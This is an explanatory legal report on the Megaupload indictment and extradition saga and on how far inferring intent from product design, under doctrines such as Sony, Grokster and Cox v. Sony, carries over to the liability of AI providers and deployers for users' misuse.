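# The Megaupload indictment and product design as evidence of intent: how far the reasoning carries over to AI providers

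## The Megaupload case and the terms needed to judge it

Megaupload was a file-hosting website that ran from 2005 until January 2012, when US authorities seized it and charged its founder, Kim Dotcom, and six colleagues with criminal copyright infringement and related offences. Prosecutors alleged that the purpose of the business was piracy. Much of their evidence came from how the site stored files, whom it paid, what it deleted and what it left in place. The law has no settled name for reasoning from how a company builds, prices and runs a product to what it wanted people to use the product for, so this report calls it "design inference".

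Anyone who has to judge a company that sells AI systems is now tempted to use the same reasoning. People use image generators to make sexual pictures of real women and coding models to break into computers. Some of the companies behind those tools may want these customers and others clearly don't, but the two can look much alike from the outside.

### The service

When a user uploaded a file to Megaupload, the site copied it to its servers and returned a link to that upload. Anyone with the link could download the file, and the user could send the link to one colleague or post it on a public forum. The steps were the same for a couple sharing a wedding video and a pirate sharing an unreleased film. In *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand described the business neutrally, as cloud storage and file sharing, before turning to the US allegations.

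Prosecutors estimated that Megaupload earned more than $150 million over the life of the business from subscriptions, which bought faster and less restricted downloads, and more than $25 million from advertising. The US Department of Justice, in *Justice Department Charges Leaders of Megaupload with Widespread Online Copyright Infringement* (2012), called the combined $175 million criminal proceeds. Prosecutors therefore counted all of the income as criminal and deducted nothing for subscribers who stored their own work. That makes sense only if the whole enterprise was criminal, which they would have to prove at trial.

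The figures for the site's size need similar care because prosecutors repeated numbers that Megaupload had advertised: one billion visits, 150 million registered users, 50 million visitors a day and four per cent of all internet traffic. The prosecutors themselves estimated the harm to copyright owners at more than $500 million. The US Department of Justice's *Release For Victim Notification*, a notice to copyright owners that followed a court order of November 2013, gives a less promotional measure of size. Investigators held a 32-character fingerprint for each file that users uploaded or tried to upload, and the plain list of fingerprints ran to more than eight gigabytes. If each line held one fingerprint and nothing else, that is about 240 million entries.

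According to the indictment, Dotcom owned 68 per cent of the main company, chief technical officer Mathias Ortmann owned 25 per cent, and Bram van der Kolk, who was in charge of programming, owned 2.5 per cent. Finn Batato ran marketing and Andrus Nomm was a programmer. The few people who profited most also directed the building of the site, so prosecutors could easily link a feature to someone who could have chosen it.

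### The charges

The final indictment had thirteen counts. Nearly all the possible prison time comes from the racketeering, money laundering and fraud counts, and comparatively little from copyright infringement itself.

| Charge | Counts | Maximum sentence per count |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit racketeering | 1 | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to commit copyright infringement | 1 | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to commit money laundering | 1 | 20 years |
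| Criminal infringement by distributing a work not yet commercially released | 1 | 5 years |
| Criminal infringement by electronic means | 4 | 5 years |
| Wire fraud | 5 | 20 years |

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Racketeering is, roughly, making a profit from organised crime. This charge let prosecutors present the company and its sister sites as one criminal organisation, which they named the "Mega Conspiracy". Wire fraud is using telecommunications to deceive people for gain. Prosecutors alleged that the company deceived copyright owners by telling them it had removed a file when it had disabled only one of several links to it.

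The money laundering count depends on intent. The payments at issue were rewards to users who uploaded popular files and fees to the firms that hosted the servers, and many lawful websites pay both. Such payments are laundering only if the business making them is already criminal. To argue that it was, prosecutors relied on their claim that the business model was "expressly designed to promote uploading of the most popular copyrighted works".

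Dotcom denies all the allegations. Fortune (2015) reported that at the first extradition hearing, his lawyers called the evidence thin and compared the site with Dropbox, the mainstream storage service. They also argued that copyright law protected the company from liability for what its users uploaded. WIND-AM's *Internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom's latest legal bid to halt deportation* reports the further defence that users, not the founders, chose to pirate material. An AI company accused of enabling abuse could make either argument almost unchanged.

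### From the raid to the Supreme Court

On 5 January 2012 a grand jury in Virginia, a panel of citizens who decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to bring charges, indicted seven men and two companies on five counts. The court unsealed the indictment on 19 January. New Zealand police, acting on a US request, arrested Dotcom, Ortmann, van der Kolk and Batato in Auckland. Investigators carried out more than twenty searches in the US and eight other countries and seized about $50 million in assets. The Virginia court also ordered the seizure of 18 domain names. On 17 February the Justice Department announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. It added fraud and further copyright charges, according to *US authorities hit Megaupload with more charges* (2012), bringing the total to thirteen.

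The shutdown also cut off people who had infringed nothing. A seizure notice replaced the site, and users had no chance to retrieve their files first. CircleID reported that dozens of servers in Virginia held material users had uploaded. Kyle Goodwin filmed high-school sports in Ohio and kept footage on Megaupload. With help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, he went to the Virginia court to get it back, and he was still asking years later. It is hard to say how many others lost their only copy of a file. Any account of the harm done by wrongly inferring intent from design should include these users' losses, though they would have suffered them even if the inference was right.

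Nomm was the first to plead guilty. Dutch police had arrested him in January 2012. He eventually agreed to go to the US, entered his plea there in 2015 and received a sentence of a year and a day.

The four men in New Zealand fought extradition. Under New Zealand law, a court decides whether a person is eligible for surrender, and the Minister of Justice then decides whether to surrender that person (Courts of New Zealand, *Dotcom v Minister of Justice & Anor*, 2026). In December 2015 the District Court found that all four had a case to answer. The Court of Appeal upheld their eligibility in 2018. Fortune (2018) noted then that Dotcom and his co-accused had always maintained their innocence. In November 2020 the Supreme Court held them eligible on twelve of the thirteen counts, all except money laundering. When that court disposed of some remaining arguments in December 2021, the US criminal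 case and the parallel civil suits against Megaupload were still on hold, according to TorrentFreak.

The US withdrew its extradition request for Batato in 2021 because he was terminally ill, and he died the next year. In 2022 Ortmann and van der Kolk offered to plead guilty to equivalent offences in New Zealand and to help the US prosecute Dotcom, including by swearing to a statement of facts about what the site was for. In June 2023 a judge sentenced Ortmann to two years and seven months and van der Kolk to two years and six months. The judge had started from ten and a half years for Ortmann and ten for van der Kolk, then took off 75 per cent for their pleas, assistance, reparation and prospects of rehabilitation.

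Dotcom then asked the New Zealand police to charge him there as well. They refused because he was not offering to plead guilty, which meant a trial would be needed, and because the US would not drop its request. On 12 August 2024 the Minister of Justice ordered his surrender. A US sentencing expert had advised the Minister that Dotcom faced between 30 and 150 years. The upper figure is the sum of the maximum sentences on the twelve remaining counts. The Minister estimated 12 to 15 years for the same conduct in New Zealand. The High Court rejected Dotcom's challenge to the order on 10 September 2025, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 1 July 2026.

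Dotcom's one remaining route is an appeal to New Zealand's Supreme Court, according to Pal's Reuters report on that judgment, *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand*. The court hears an appeal of this kind only if it first grants leave, or permission. Dotcom has applied for leave (SC 81/2026), and the 17 August 2026 version of the Courts of New Zealand's *Supreme Court case information* (2026) recorded no decision on the application. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Dotcom has argued on X that his criminal case should end because of the US Supreme Court's 2026 judgment for the internet provider Cox Communications in a civil dispute with record labels.

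No US jury has weighed the evidence against Dotcom, and three of the seven men pleaded guilty without a trial. The New Zealand rulings on eligibility for extradition decided only whether the US had shown a case fit for trial, and the judges relied largely on the US's own summary of its evidence. The 2025 and 2026 judgments concern decisions by the Minister and the police, and the length of a likely sentence. Fourteen years of litigation have produced much extradition law, but no court has resolved the factual dispute over why Megaupload had the features it had.

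### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers distinguish several mental states a person can have towards a harm. Suppose a woman rents her spare garage to a man who fills it with stolen bicycles. Her actions, handing over a key and collecting rent, are the same whatever she knows or intends.

She acts with purpose if she wants the garage to help the man hide stolen bicycles, for example because she takes a cut of every sale. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, defines purpose in terms of a person's "conscious object". The scheme's chance of success matters little, because she can want it to succeed even if she expects the police to find the bicycles within the week.

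In another version of the case, she takes no cut. The man has told her that the bicycles are stolen, but she charges him what she would charge anyone and would be just as content with a tenant who stored furniture. She has knowledge because she is aware, or practically certain, of what the garage is being used for, without wanting it to be used that way.

In another version he has told her nothing, but she has seen cut locks on the floor. She realises there is a serious chance the bicycles are stolen, but keeps renting to him without further thought. This is recklessness, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She must have noticed the risk herself; if she didn't, she is at most negligent. The risk must also be unjustifiable. Nearly every useful thing carries some risk of misuse, and a person who runs such a risk for a good enough reason is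 not reckless.

Finally, suppose the cut locks have convinced her the bicycles are probably stolen. The police publish the serial numbers of missing bicycles, and she could compare them in five minutes. Instead she tells the man to keep the bicycles under a sheet and never talk about them. This is wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) requires both believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court treated a person who meets both conditions as having knowledge. The sheet distinguishes her from the merely reckless landlady, who also failed to check but did nothing to keep herself from finding out.

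A landlord who rents out a hundred garages may be sure that two or three of her tenants deal in stolen goods without knowing which. A company whose service has 150 million registered users is in the same position, and so is the provider of any widely used AI system. Each knows that somebody is misusing its product today. Because every large company has this statistical knowledge, it cannot by itself distinguish a company that wants misuse from one that does not. Distinguishing them requires either more specific knowledge or something beyond knowledge.

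### Why proof of intent is usually indirect

No one can inspect the landlady's mind, and people seldom confess. Those who do often get something in return, as Ortmann and van der Kolk did. A jury therefore infers her intent from what she did and said. It might hear that she charged twice the going rent, painted over the garage window, and texted the man to come after dark.

Each of these facts has a possible innocent explanation. Garages may be scarce in her street, and people paint over windows to keep burglars from looking in. How strongly a fact counts against her depends on how much more common it is among people who want to hide stolen goods than among people who don't. If most landlords on the street paint over their windows, the paint is almost no evidence against her. Several facts are also not always stronger evidence than one, because they can share an innocent explanation. A landlady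 who is afraid of burglars will both paint the window and fit a heavier lock.

Intent is also harder to judge in a company, which has no mind of its own. US federal courts generally attribute to a company the intent of employees who act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, which is how a grand jury could indict Megaupload Limited alongside the men who ran it. But the engineer who builds a feature, the manager who approves it and the salesman who advertises it may each have wanted something different. The product results from all their decisions, so it is easy to infer too much about intent from it. It is still attractive as evidence because it existed before anyone was facing charges.

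### Providers and deployers

Megaupload wrote the software, ran the website, stored the files and collected the money. With AI these jobs are often divided. A provider, in the sense needed here, is the company that offers an AI product to its users, whether as a finished application or as a model that other firms can connect to. A deployer is a business that builds its own product on another company's model. If a travel agency puts a booking assistant on its website and the assistant runs on a model rented from an AI laboratory, the laboratory is the provider and the agency the deployer. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same two words differently. There a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity, and a business that sells a system under its own name may itself count as a provider.)

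The distinction between provider and deployer matters because only one of them may have the relevant intent. A deployer can take a general-purpose model, use the product's name and sales page to advertise undressed photographs of classmates, and charge by the picture. The product's design and pricing are then evidence of the deployer's intent, but they are evidence of the provider's intent only to the extent that the provider knew of the product, helped shape it or chose not to find out about it.

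## Decide which state of mind must be proved

Suppose a storage site learns that one of its files is a pirated film and leaves it online because the film brings in visitors. A plaintiff who can prove this has nearly won if the law requires only knowledge. If the law requires purpose, the site can still reply that it wanted visitors and did not care what they watched. A reviewer therefore can't tell how much a product's features matter until they have settled which law applies.

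For more than fifty years, US federal courts held a company liable for its users' copyright infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In March 2026, the Supreme Court replaced that test with a stricter one drawn from two of its earlier cases.

### Sony and Grokster

In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because customers were taping the studios' programmes. Sony knew that some buyers would build up libraries of copied films. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. Most Betamax owners recorded programmes to watch later, known as "time-shifting", and the Court considered that lawful. It borrowed from patent law the principle that the seller of an ordinary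 article of commerce is not liable for what each buyer does with it.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that the majority worded its standard three ways in three consecutive sentences. A product could pass by being "widely used" for legitimate purposes, by merely being capable of "substantial" lawful uses, or by being capable of "commercially significant" ones. A machine that most people use lawfully meets all three versions, so the Court did not need to choose.

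The file-sharing companies Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and most of what people copied was music and film they had not paid for. The lower courts cleared both companies because the software could also carry lawful files. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the lower courts had misread *Sony*, which only stopped courts from presuming intent "solely from the design or distribution" of a product with substantial lawful uses. Plaintiffs could still prove an unlawful purpose with other evidence. Under this rule, called inducement, a company is liable for the resulting infringement if it distributes a product in order to promote infringement and shows that purpose by what it says or by other active steps.

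The Court cited three facts as evidence of purpose. First, StreamCast and Grokster had both tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service then being sued for mass infringement. StreamCast had put advertisements on Napster users' screens, and Grokster had tried to divert people searching for Napster to its own website. Second, neither company had tried to develop a filter to reduce infringement. Third, both earned their money from advertising, so their income rose with use, most of which was infringing.

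The Court gave the missing filter and the advertising income much less independent weight than the pursuit of Napster's users. It said in a footnote that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not find a company liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses. It also said that the advertising evidence "alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent". Neither fact is strong evidence of intent by itself, because nearly every website that carries advertising earns more when people use it more, and many small software companies never build a copyright filter. Experts also disagreed about whether Grokster could have built a good one. Both facts mattered more because other evidence showed that the companies had sought out infringers.

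In *Grokster*, the Court held that the studios had enough evidence to go forward and sent the case back to the lower courts. It did not find the defendants liable, though people often describe the decision that way.

The justices also disagreed about how much lawful use is enough. An expert for the studios had classified 75 per cent of the files available through Grokster as the plaintiffs' own works and another 15 per cent as probably copyrighted, and could not classify the rest. Justice Ginsburg thought the evidence of lawful use was weak, and noted that even a large number of lawful copies might be a small share of the total. Justice Breyer thought the evidence was sufficient, and wanted courts to count lawful uses that were likely to develop later. The majority left the question open, and it matters again because one of the two surviving routes to civil liability depends on it.

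### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access. In 2013 and 2014, record labels including Sony Music (this time Sony was a copyright owner) had a monitoring firm send Cox notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* puts the number of notices at 163,148. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings and ended with disconnection. In those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. According to Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it.

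A Virginia jury awarded the labels $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. The court relied on evidence that Cox had traced repeat infringement to particular accounts, expected it to continue, and kept those accounts open to avoid losing revenue.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. He wrote that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can show this intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one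 without "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses. Neither applied to Cox, because it had warned and suspended infringers and internet access has many lawful uses.

The Fourth Circuit had treated Cox's wish to keep its customers' fees as evidence of bad intent. But in considering vicarious liability, a separate doctrine based on control and profit, the same court had noted that subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Cox would have earned the same amount if they had all stopped infringing, whereas Grokster would have lost most of its audience. A reviewer can therefore help distinguish purpose from tolerance by asking what would happen to the company's income if the misuse stopped and the customers stayed. This is only a rough guide, because a company can profit from misuse it would prefer to be rid of.

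Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning. She wrote that *Sony* and *Grokster* had left other kinds of liability open, including civil aiding and abetting under the common law. She would have let a court infer intent when a provider was substantially certain that its help would lead to a particular wrong. Cox would still have won, because after three notices about a family home it would not know whether a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password was responsible. This point would be less help to a file host, which can see the exact file and the account that uploaded it.

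She also warned that the ruling would make the safe harbours obsolete, since internet providers would no longer face a realistic risk of secondary liability. There was an early sign of this when Google, sued by textbook publishers over advertisements for counterfeit books, dropped its safe-harbour defence after *Cox*. The judge then found that the publishers no longer had a reason to see the infringement notices other people had sent, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports. A change in the required state of mind can therefore change which records a plaintiff can obtain.

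Trademark law shows that liability can depend on which test applies. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that this is almost the same standard the Court disapproved for copyright in *Cox*, and expects defendants to attack it. For now, it remains an older and potentially broader test than those for copyright and patents, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. A company that keeps serving a customer it knows is infringing may therefore be liable if the customer sells fake handbags but not if he sells pirated songs.

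### How courts have applied Cox

The first important AI ruling concerned training data. Three authors sued the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also distributes a toolkit for building language models. They alleged that the toolkit included scripts that customers could use to download and prepare The Pile, a large collection of text that included about 196,640 books. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit was a general-purpose product like Cox's internet service. NVIDIA (2026) also argued in its brief that inducement means something like outward-facing promotion, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it marketed the toolkit for downloading copyrighted content.

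On 5 May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the contributory claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he considered the scripts separately from the toolkit and accepted for now the allegation that their only purpose was to speed up infringement. He also held that advertising is only one example of inducement, and that writing and distributing code to fetch the files could be another. This fits well with *Grokster*, where the Court called proving a message to the public the "preeminent but not exclusive" way to show that a company took active steps.

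The tailored-service part of the ruling is more open to challenge. A plaintiff who can divide a product finely enough will always find a component that only infringers need, so any product can be made to look tailored to infringement. Here the scripts were easy to separate from the rest of the product, because NVIDIA had allegedly written them for one named dataset, The Pile. But The Pile also contained text other than the books, as NVIDIA pointed out elsewhere in its motion. If customers had lawful reasons to download that text, the scripts also had a lawful use, and the plaintiffs would have to rely on inducement.

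*Grecco v. Twitter*, decided on 31 March 2026, is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. The photographer Michael Grecco alleged that he had sent Twitter (now X) takedown notices for 111 copyrighted items and that the company did nothing. The judge let his contributory claim proceed. She distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Twitter had received detailed notices, had taken no action and had allegedly acted wilfully.

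Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, reads the ruling sympathetically, on the ground that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored specific notices. That difference is real, but it has no obvious place in the new test. Cox's warnings helped it because they were evidence against inducement. A company that sends no warnings is not necessarily inducing anyone, and the footnote in *Grokster* about failing to prevent infringement supports this point. The judge held that leaving the pictures up did not show an aim of promoting infringement, and she did not find that Twitter was a tailored service. She instead applied the old test of knowledge and material contribution. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that she had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled, and notes that Cox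 had also received a great many notices.

Frankfurt Kurnit also takes *Grecco* to mean that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness. This reading seems doubtful, because wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and under *Cox* even actual knowledge is not enough unless the provider also encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

Grecco's stronger argument may be that Twitter infringed directly by continuing to display the pictures after he complained. The judge accepted that argument too, but a judge in northern California rejected a similar one in *Art Records v. YouTube* on 9 June 2026, so the point is unsettled among trial courts. Other plaintiffs have had less success with knowledge alone. In *Lee v. SBS*, the court applied the new standard to allegations that eBay knew of infringing listings and ruled for eBay on the contributory claim, according to *eBay Defeats Contributory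 Copyright Claim* on Eric Goldman's blog.

Several AI companies have since relied on *Cox*. OpenAI asked for judgment against news publishers who had argued that it materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The publishers then dropped the claims, and Judge Stein made most of the dismissals final in August 2026 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). Ziff Davis, another publisher in the litigation, may bring its claims about newer models again. The judge also refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that they had failed to justify the change so late in the case. The orders show that experienced plaintiffs thought the old theory would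 no longer work, but not what evidence would prove that an AI provider had induced its users to infringe.

The Midjourney case may come closer to answering that. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing the company over its image generator. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that it had not encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios replied in August that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. Both arguments concern what Midjourney encouraged far more than what it knew.

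In May another California judge let the studios' direct and secondary claims proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) says both claims rest on the system's ability to produce near-perfect likenesses of famous characters. That ability may be good evidence that the company itself infringed, but it is weak evidence of inducement by itself, because a generator can have the ability without anyone at the company urging people to use it.

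### Wilful infringement, conspiracy and aiding

The Megaupload prosecutors had to use criminal statutes. They charged the defendants with infringing copyright themselves, aiding and abetting infringement by others, and conspiring to infringe. Each charge has its own state-of-mind requirement.

Criminal infringement must be wilful. Under the Copyright Act, proof of copying or distribution does not establish wilfulness by itself, and federal courts have generally required proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The infringement must also fall into one of three categories: infringement for commercial advantage or private financial gain, copying or distributing works worth more than $1,000 within 180 days, or putting a work online before its commercial release.

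In a civil suit, Megaupload could succeed with Dotcom's safe-harbour argument only by showing that it had met the conditions for protection. In a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove wilfulness, a defendant who honestly but wrongly believed that the company had met them could argue that he did not act wilfully. A form for reporting infringing files might then help the defence even if it worked badly, provided the jury believed that the people who built it thought it was adequate.

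For conspiracy, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended someone to carry out the agreed crime. Two Supreme Court cases show when a seller has joined a customer's conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court cleared merchants who had supplied sugar, yeast and cans that ended up in illegal distilleries. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could use. The company offered discounts for bulk orders and kept selling after the authorities warned it about such customers. Unlike the sugar, that much morphine had hardly any innocent use for its buyer, and the Court allowed the jury to infer from the drug, the quantities and the sales methods that the company wanted the illegal trade to continue.

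Aiding and abetting requires an act that helps a crime and an intention to help it succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of its nature has the necessary intention. In a footnote, it left open whether the same is true of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used. Most of the interesting questions about online services concern people in the shop owner's position.

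### Taamneh and Smith & Wesson

The Court has since considered such suppliers in two civil cases. Both decisions were unanimous and drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, failed to remove enough of its material, and ran recommendation systems that showed it to sympathetic users. The statute imposed liability on anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The Court held that the relatives had to allege conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and that general awareness that terrorists were among the users was not enough. The companies had given the group no special treatment, and their recommendation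 systems matched all content to users in the same way.

The Court did not fix how much knowledge or help liability requires. The more direct and substantial the help, the more readily a court may infer that the helper meant to take part. When the help is remote or routine, plaintiffs need stronger evidence of intent. The justices also accepted that a provider that helped a group systematically enough might be liable for everything the group did.

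*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) dealt directly with design. Mexico accused US gun makers of aiding unlawful sales to traffickers by supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, declining to impose stricter rules on dealers, and designing and marketing guns to appeal to drug cartels. Its examples included military-style rifles, pistols with Spanish-language names or engravings of Mexican heroes, and guns with serial numbers that were easy to remove.

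The Court found this insufficient. Mexico had not identified particular unlawful sales the makers had helped bring about, or particular dealers they had allegedly assisted. The makers sold to everybody through the same distribution system. Failing to impose stricter rules was an omission, which rarely counts as aiding unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. The rifles were also popular with lawful buyers, and a pistol with a Spanish name might appeal to millions of law-abiding Americans. A design feature that attracted criminals was therefore weak evidence when it also attracted many other people.

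These cases protect a provider that offers everyone the same service and polices it imperfectly, but they protect it much less once it starts giving a known wrongdoer special treatment. If an AI provider learns that a customer is running a fraud and then raises that customer's usage limits, offers a discount or helps to fix a broken script, its position becomes less like that of the gun makers and more like that of the drug company in *Direct Sales*.

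### Whether secondary infringement is a crime

Dotcom's lawyers have long argued that the core of the US case relies on a civil doctrine and describes an offence that doesn't exist. No section of the Copyright Act makes it a crime to contribute to another person's infringement. Judges created civil liability for doing so, but the Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal judges can't create crimes.

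The prosecution answers that Congress did write the necessary laws, but outside the Copyright Act. One federal statute treats anyone who aids, abets or induces a federal crime as if they had committed it. Another punishes conspiracy to commit any federal crime. Prosecutors use both in drug, fraud and theft cases, and neither statute excludes copyright.

This convincingly answers the claim that no such crime exists, but it commits prosecutors to proving more than a civil plaintiff had to prove under the old test. They must first prove that someone committed a crime the defendants could have aided. A student who downloads one album for her own use may not have committed one. An uploader who collected rewards for posting pirated films is much more likely to have done so, because he infringed for money. Prosecutors must then prove that the defendants wanted to help him succeed. Dotcom's objection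 would be sound if a judge told jurors that knowledge and a material contribution were enough, which is no longer true even in a civil case.

Justice Thomas wrote in *Cox* that when Congress intends to impose secondary liability, it ordinarily does so expressly. Both sides can use this. The defence can argue that the Copyright Act contains no such express provision, and prosecutors can respond that the aiding-and-abetting statute is one.

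### What Cox changes for the Megaupload charges

Dotcom's claim that *Cox* should end his case is too broad. The decision concerns civil liability for what users do, but several of the allegations against him concern his and his colleagues' own conduct. According to the indictment, staff copied videos directly from YouTube to fill Megavideo, the group's streaming site. If a jury found that they did so wilfully and that the other elements of the crime were present, it could convict without any theory of secondary liability.

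The wire fraud counts are also separate, because they depend on what Megaupload told copyright owners about the files they had reported and on whether it meant to deceive them. The defence might argue that the owners were denied accurate information but lost no money or property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information useful for an economic decision is not enough for federal wire fraud.

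*Cox* matters most where the prosecutors rely on things Megaupload failed to do. The company allegedly disabled one link to a file and left others working. Under the old civil test, this habit would have been strong evidence because it shows that the company knew about an infringing file and kept it available. Under *Cox*, it is not inducement by itself. It would still count toward the fraud charge if the company told copyright owners that the file was gone. For the aiding charge, its value depends on why the company left the other links in place.

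The payments to uploaders are more damaging to the defence. Prosecutors allege that Megaupload knowingly rewarded people for bringing in popular copyrighted works. Paying someone for a specific kind of infringement is active encouragement on any reading of *Grokster* or *Cox*. A jury would have to decide whether the company paid for infringement or paid for popular files and happened to attract infringers.

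It would be much harder to call Megaupload a tailored service. Its users also stored their own work, as the sports film-maker in Ohio did, and any file host can claim similar lawful uses. Prosecutors would have to argue that such use was too small to be substantial, but Justices Ginsburg and Breyer disagreed over whether a court should count lawful uses in absolute numbers or as a share of the total.

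### How New Zealand matched the charges

The New Zealand courts tested the same allegations against different offences. A country normally extradites a person only for conduct that it also treats as criminal, a rule called double criminality. The judges therefore had to ask whether the alleged acts would have been crimes if committed in New Zealand. They did not have to find a local statute with the same name, and they did not decide whether the US charges were sound in US law.

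The obvious match was a section of New Zealand's Copyright Act that applies to a person who, in the course of a business, distributes an "object" that he knows to be an infringing copy. The defendants argued that Parliament had written it for physical goods such as counterfeit discs. In 2017 the High Court agreed that the section did not cover putting files online, but found the men eligible for extradition anyway because the alleged conduct also amounted to a conspiracy to defraud. The higher courts held that a digital file could be an "object".

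The New Zealand offence requires the defendant to know that the copy is infringing, whereas wilfulness in the US generally requires knowledge that the conduct is illegal. Evidence that could support the New Zealand offence would therefore not necessarily prove the American one. The racketeering charge has no close equivalent by name in New Zealand. The nearest offence is participation in an organised criminal group, to which Ortmann and van der Kolk later pleaded guilty. The Supreme Court found no New Zealand offence matching the money laundering charge, so it allowed extradition on only twelve counts.

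### How much proof each stage requires

Even after a reviewer has identified the state of mind that must be proved, a ruling that evidence is "sufficient" can mean very different things at different stages of a case.

| Stage | What the decision-maker sees | What is necessary | Has the Megaupload evidence met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | A grand jury hears the prosecution's evidence, normally without a defence reply | Probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the accused committed the crime | Yes, in 2012 |
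| Extradition | A New Zealand judge reads mainly a US summary of the evidence | A case on which a properly instructed jury could convict | Yes, on twelve of thirteen counts |
| Civil motion to dismiss | A US judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true | A plausible claim | Not a test of evidence; an earlier complaint passed in part |
| Civil trial | A judge or jury hears both sides | More likely than not | No trial |
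| Criminal trial | A jury hears both sides | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No trial |

Perfect 10, a publisher of adult photographs, filed the earlier complaint against Megaupload before the raid. In July 2011 a federal judge in California let its claims of direct and contributory infringement proceed. She found it plausible that Megaupload was more than a passive store for files, based on features of the business that included its payments to uploaders and its separate websites for different kinds of media. She accepted an inference from design, but she was assuming that Perfect 10's allegations were true and applying a test for contributory infringement that the Supreme Court has since rejected. The case ended without a trial.

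*Nazemian* and *Grecco* were also decisions on the pleadings. The judge in *Nazemian* found only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that NVIDIA's scripts had no lawful use. *Grokster* was decided one stage later, after the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. The Court decided that the evidence was strong enough for the case to survive a request for judgment without trial.

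Guilty pleas don't fit in the table. A US judge who accepts one must find a factual basis for it, but nobody cross-examines the witnesses or presents the innocent explanation. The pleas of Nomm, Ortmann and van der Kolk are therefore evidence. A jury might hear about them from the men themselves and could weigh what each man gained by pleading. The New Zealand judges did not have to decide whether the innocent explanation of Megaupload's design was more convincing than the guilty one.

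## Test each design feature against an innocent explanation

A reviewer needs to know how common a feature is among honest companies to choose between a guilty and an innocent explanation of it. Advertisements on a file host are poor evidence that its owners wanted piracy, since most free websites carry them. Paying users to post popular files is better evidence because fewer honest hosts do it.

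### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a provider would have a feature if it intended misuse, divided by the probability that it would have the feature if it did not. If the ratio is 1, the feature is equally likely in both cases and is no evidence either way. A ratio well above 1 counts against the provider, and a ratio below 1 counts in its favour.

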